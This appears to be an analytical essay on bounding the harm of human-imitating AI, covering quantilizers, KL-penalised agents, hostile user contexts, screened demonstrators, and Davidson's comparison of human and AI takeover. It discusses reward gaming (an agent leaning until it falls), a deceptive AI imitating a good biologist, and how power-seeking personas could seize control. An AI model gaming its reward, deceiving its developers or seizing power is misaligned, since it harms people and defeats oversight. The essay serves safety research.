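The average version of the bound guarantees that an ideal imitator does as much harm on average as its demonstrators, provided it meets the same mix of situations. A thousand imitators answering ordinary email would commit about as much fraud per message as ordinary people do.

But developers usually want better results than an average person gets, and selecting for results can make harmful behavior more common. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit this in a 2016 workshop paper, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. She called her design a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it aims for something between a person and an agent that pursues the highest possible score. It works as follows:

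1. It starts from a base distribution: the actions a person might take, each with the probability that a person would take it.
2. It ranks those actions by how well they are likely to score on the task.
3. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution and picks from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

When q is 1, the quantilizer purely imitates people. As q shrinks toward zero, it comes close to always taking the best-scoring action that any person would take.

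The probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to q, so the quantilizer divides them by q to make them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people, which means that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary human behavior

The limit is 10 times the ordinary harm when q is 0.1 and 100 times when q is 0.01. It holds even if the designer has no idea which actions are harmful.

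Suppose one person in a million would do a million units of harm and everyone else would do none. The average harm is then 1 unit per person. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 units, compared with a worst case of a million. It reaches 100 only if the harmful action is among the best-scoring 1 percent, where its probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the harmful action is outside that 1 percent, the quantilizer never takes it.

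Fraud would probably score well on a task like making money, so expecting the full 100 is sensible. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. A quantilizing agent does nearly as well as possible on average if those situations are a small enough fraction of the total, but Everitt and colleagues warn that they are often the ones the agent prefers.

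A quantilizer is much safer than an agent trained with the usual penalty for straying from an imitator, because it limits the probability of each action separately, while a KL penalty constrains only an average over all actions. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(100), or about 4.6. An agent that maximized reward within the same KL limit could take the one-in-a-million action about 38 percent of the time.

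### Hostile users, long plans and many runs

The quantilizer's bound depends on its base distribution, and if that distribution comes from a language model, a user can change it by choosing the context. Suppose the user chooses a context that the malicious person is a million times as likely to write as anyone else is. Malicious behavior then makes up half of the base distribution, and even pure imitation does about 500,000 units of expected harm. The quantilizer's bound rises to 50 million, which is useless because no single run can do more than a million units of harm.

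| How the system acts | Expected harm per run, in units |
|---|---|
| Pure imitation, ordinary contexts | 1 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1, ordinary contexts | At most 10 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01, ordinary contexts | At most 100 |
| Reward-seeking agent with a KL limit of 4.6 | Up to about 380,000 |
| Pure imitation, context chosen by a hostile user | About 500,000 |
| The malicious person | 1,000,000 |

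The number of runs matters even if nobody is hostile. If a catastrophe occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs is about 63 percent. Pure imitation would take a million runs to reach the same risk. The bound on total expected harm grows in proportion to the number of runs, so no value of q makes a system safe at every scale.

Long plans are a bigger problem. Suppose a crime takes three steps and one person in 100 would take each step after taking the ones before it, so that one in a million would complete the crime. A quantilizer that chose the whole plan at once, with q at 0.01, would commit the crime at most once in 10,000 runs. If it chose each step separately and the criminal step always scored best, it would commit the crime every time. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games like this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*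 extends her idea to long sequences of decisions by assuming that the harms of different decisions are independent. That is reasonable for a series of small thefts, but not for a plot in which the early steps do harm only if someone completes the last one.

Another weakness is that people do hidden good as well as hidden harm. Suppose that among every 1,000 people, one secretly does 1,000 units of harm and another prevents 1,000 units by reporting a crime, so the net harm is zero. A quantilizer that ranks actions by profit might keep the criminal's action and drop the whistleblower's. With q at 0.01, it could then do 100 units of net harm per run on average. Carey (2019) proves a general version of this in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only exact copying of the demonstrators has any guarantee.

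His essay *When to use quantilization* (2019) argues that this is the right way to model fully general, autonomous work, because its actions can have complicated effects far into the future. Pure imitation would then be the theoretically safe choice, but Carey thinks it could give us little more than faster human reasoning. Faster reasoning and more copies also mean more runs, so the per-run guarantee would have to cover a growing number of them.

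Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple video games and simulations in which the score the agent saw differed from what its designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize those points leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agent in all three tests. But only one quantilizer, with q at 0.01 in the hopping task, clearly beat imitation, and in the other two tests quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theorem's guarantee applied to one of those other two tests, not to the hopping task, so the results support the theorem only weakly.

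Nobody seems to have built a quantilizer on the scale of a modern language model. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training one an open problem. A simple approximation is to sample 100 answers from an imitator and use the best, which makes any answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be from a single sample. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues against this because the extra computation adds little ability compared with using a bigger model.

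Another problem with the average version is that it multiplies the average harm, which nobody knows because harm is heavy-tailed, and no choice of q can fix this.

### No worse than a chosen group

A developer could instead train an imitator only on trusted people. This version resists hostile prompts better, because a malicious kind of person with zero weight stays at zero whatever the user writes. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues, about an imitator that asks its demonstrator for help, also supports this version.

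The main problem is finding enough people. If 2 percent of candidates are malicious and screening catches nine out of ten of them, about one in 490 of the people who pass is malicious, and a group of 100 of them has about an 82 percent chance of containing none. That could be good enough for a system with a narrow job.

A large language model needs much more text than 100 people can write. Someone who wrote 1,000 words every day for 50 years would produce about 18 million words, so ten trillion words would take about 550,000 such authors. The same screening would let about 1,100 malicious people through. Screening would lower the share of malicious authors but not guarantee zero, and a user could make up for their lower weight in the model with a few more sentences of context.

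Developers can also train on everyone and then steer the model toward good people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt that describes the writer as a good person trying to accomplish a task. The model might still imitate someone who wrongly believes he is good, since he would fit the prompt too. Asking for a good and extremely capable person gets better work but raises the risk. A brilliant biologist with kind intentions might invent something that makes engineered pandemics easier. If the developer then samples many answers and keeps the best, the selected answers imitate increasingly unlikely authors, possibly including a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

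Even a perfect choice of people to imitate protects only against malice in those people. Honest people help criminals who lie to them, and an imitator of honest people might do the same, as the 2025 espionage case suggests. Decent people also sometimes do terrible things under pressure, and a developer who chose them in peaceful conditions wouldn't know how they would act in a war.

The group's abilities also limit what an imitator can do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) compares an imitator with a pessimistic agent that also asks a human mentor for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter expect the imitator to act mostly as its mentor would. They prefer the pessimistic agent because it might do much better than some mentors, though they can prove this only in a toy case. A company under competitive pressure would likewise be tempted to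 give up some of the safety of imitation for better performance.

### No worse than the worst person

The worst-case version of the bound holds up best against a hostile user, but it guarantees the least. It allows anything that some person in the data would do, including fraud or mass murder, and doesn't limit how many copies of the model do it. A real model could also exceed the bound by combining one person's motives with another's knowledge.

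The human bound is more useful at the existential level. Past tyrants faced resistance and eventually died, and they wanted at least some of their subjects alive. A faithful imitator would copy the desire to keep some subjects alive, because it is part of how tyrants behave. But it wouldn't inherit their mortality, and whether anyone could resist it would depend on the world around it. An imitator of the worst ruler in history might keep humanity alive and rule it indefinitely, which would still be existential harm.

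Even the protection against extinction is incomplete. Rulers have wanted living subjects partly because they needed farmers, soldiers and taxpayers. If machines did all that work, a tyrant might want only enough people to admire him. Tyrants have also tried to wipe out whole peoples while keeping others alive, so a wish for subjects doesn't protect everyone.

People who want everyone dead are different, because they don't need subjects to rule. If even one such person wrote some of the training data, the worst-case version of the bound excludes extinction only because that person doesn't know how to cause it.

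### Would a human tyrant be worse than an AI?

If we lose control of an AI, one that copies human motives might not be the safer kind. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that a world takeover by a person using AI might be worse than one by an AI. Davidson, who also led the report on AI-enabled coups, calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in it.

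Davidson expects an average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than an average human does. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that people still benefit from immoral behavior when nobody catches them. Developers, by contrast, reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and they can monitor an AI more closely than society can monitor a person.

But the answer depends on the kind of person or AI that would take over. Davidson thinks the person would probably be self-obsessed, with the dark traits that psychologists measure, and might also be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals might waste the future without wanting anyone to suffer. He also thinks an AI able to take over would be very competent and would avoid some disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

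Davidson leans toward thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, despite several arguments he gives against that view. Nobody knows much about the values of future AIs, so the worst of them could be much worse than the worst people. A takeover would be evidence that the developers' safety training had failed, perhaps completely. Future models may also get most of their training in automated environments that reward productivity instead of kindness. And a callous person who already ruled the world would have less to gain by mistreating others.

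His argument counts against imitation. He expects AI to be kind because of training that comes after the imitation stage, but imitators learn from text that contains the human malice he fears. A pure imitator that took over would probably be more like the human ruler he describes than the AI he describes. Selection for personas that seize power would make this worse. If one persona in 1,000 were malicious, and malicious personas were 1,000 times as likely to seize power, about half of all takeovers would be by malicious personas.

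Optimists about humanlike AI argue that we already know how to live with beings like ourselves. Laws, wages, reputation and friendship keep most people's behavior tolerable, even that of many people with bad motives. If an AI had human motives and no more power than a person, the same arrangements might work for it. But people who hold this view often make an exception for AI that is far more capable than anyone else. The police can't catch a criminal who is always several steps ahead, and the record of people with unchecked power is terrible.

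Davidson's argument is mostly compatible with the optimists' argument, because he asks what happens after someone has won, while they want nobody to win. Both imply that human motives become much more dangerous when nobody can check them. The main disagreement is about whether humanlike AI would stay at human levels of power. A single copy might, but a million copies working for one person would together have far more power than an ordinary citizen, even if each copy was no smarter than a human.

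Ordinary motives could also be a problem if AI systems came to outnumber people, since laws may do little to protect a minority when the majority writes them. In the forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett compared humans in that situation to hunter-gatherers facing industrial societies. He added that younger generations can already hurt older ones by voting for less medical spending or higher taxes on wealth. Vasco Grilo, who had opened the discussion, didn't think a shrinking human share of the world's resources was a great risk in itself, unless people suffered much more than usual while losing control.

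### Weak or well-meaning?

An AI can be safe because it can't do much harm, or because it could but wouldn't. In Cohen and Hutter's argument, the premise about control relies on the AI's weakness, and the premise about extinction relies on its motives.

Safety that comes from a model's weakness is easier to check. A developer can test whether a model can plan a cyberattack or troubleshoot a virology experiment, and can limit its access to money, tools and other copies of itself. But this safety weakens as models improve, and a single new tool can remove it. A harmless chatbot may become dangerous once it can send email and move money.

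A system that is safe because its motives are decent should stay safe as it becomes more powerful, so this kind of safety is much more valuable than safety that comes from weakness. It is also much harder to confirm, because a weak system with bad motives can behave exactly like one with good motives when neither has the chance to do serious harm.

A useful test of a safety claim is to ask whether the system would still be safe if it were ten times as capable or ran in ten times as many copies. If it probably would, the claim relies on the system's motives and needs evidence about them. If nobody knows, the system is safe only while it stays weak, and its developer should say which limits keep it weak.

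### What a safety claim has to state

Cohen and Hutter write that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from AI systems that plan over the long term, and they worry that heavy restrictions on imitators would delay the restrictions that are really needed. Their argument supports a lighter rule for extinction risk, but to justify one for fraud or mass killing, a developer would have to state several things beyond "it only imitates people."

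Whether a claim based on averages holds depends partly on who chooses the context. Suppose a public model does a billion runs, and an ordinary run turns malicious one time in a million, which gives about 1,000 malicious runs. If one run in 100,000 also has a hostile user whose context raises the chance of malice to one half, those 10,000 runs add about 5,000 malicious ones. Hostile users then account for about five sixths of the malicious runs, though they make up only 0.001 percent of all runs. Anyone making a claim based on averages therefore has to show that outsiders can't write the context or explain how the developer stops the hostile ones who do.

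A useful bound also depends on how many copies will run, for how long and with what access. A model that drafts letters for one office might do 1,000 runs a month. If one run in a million is malicious, the chance of a malicious run in a year would be about 1 percent. The same model used in a public service would almost certainly have hundreds of malicious runs over a billion runs. A safety claim that covers the office therefore doesn't cover the public service.

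Anyone making the claim also has to state whether the copies' errors are shared, because the same average rate of malice can mean scattered incidents or a small chance that every copy turns malicious at once. A developer without evidence that the errors are independent should plan for the possibility that they are shared.
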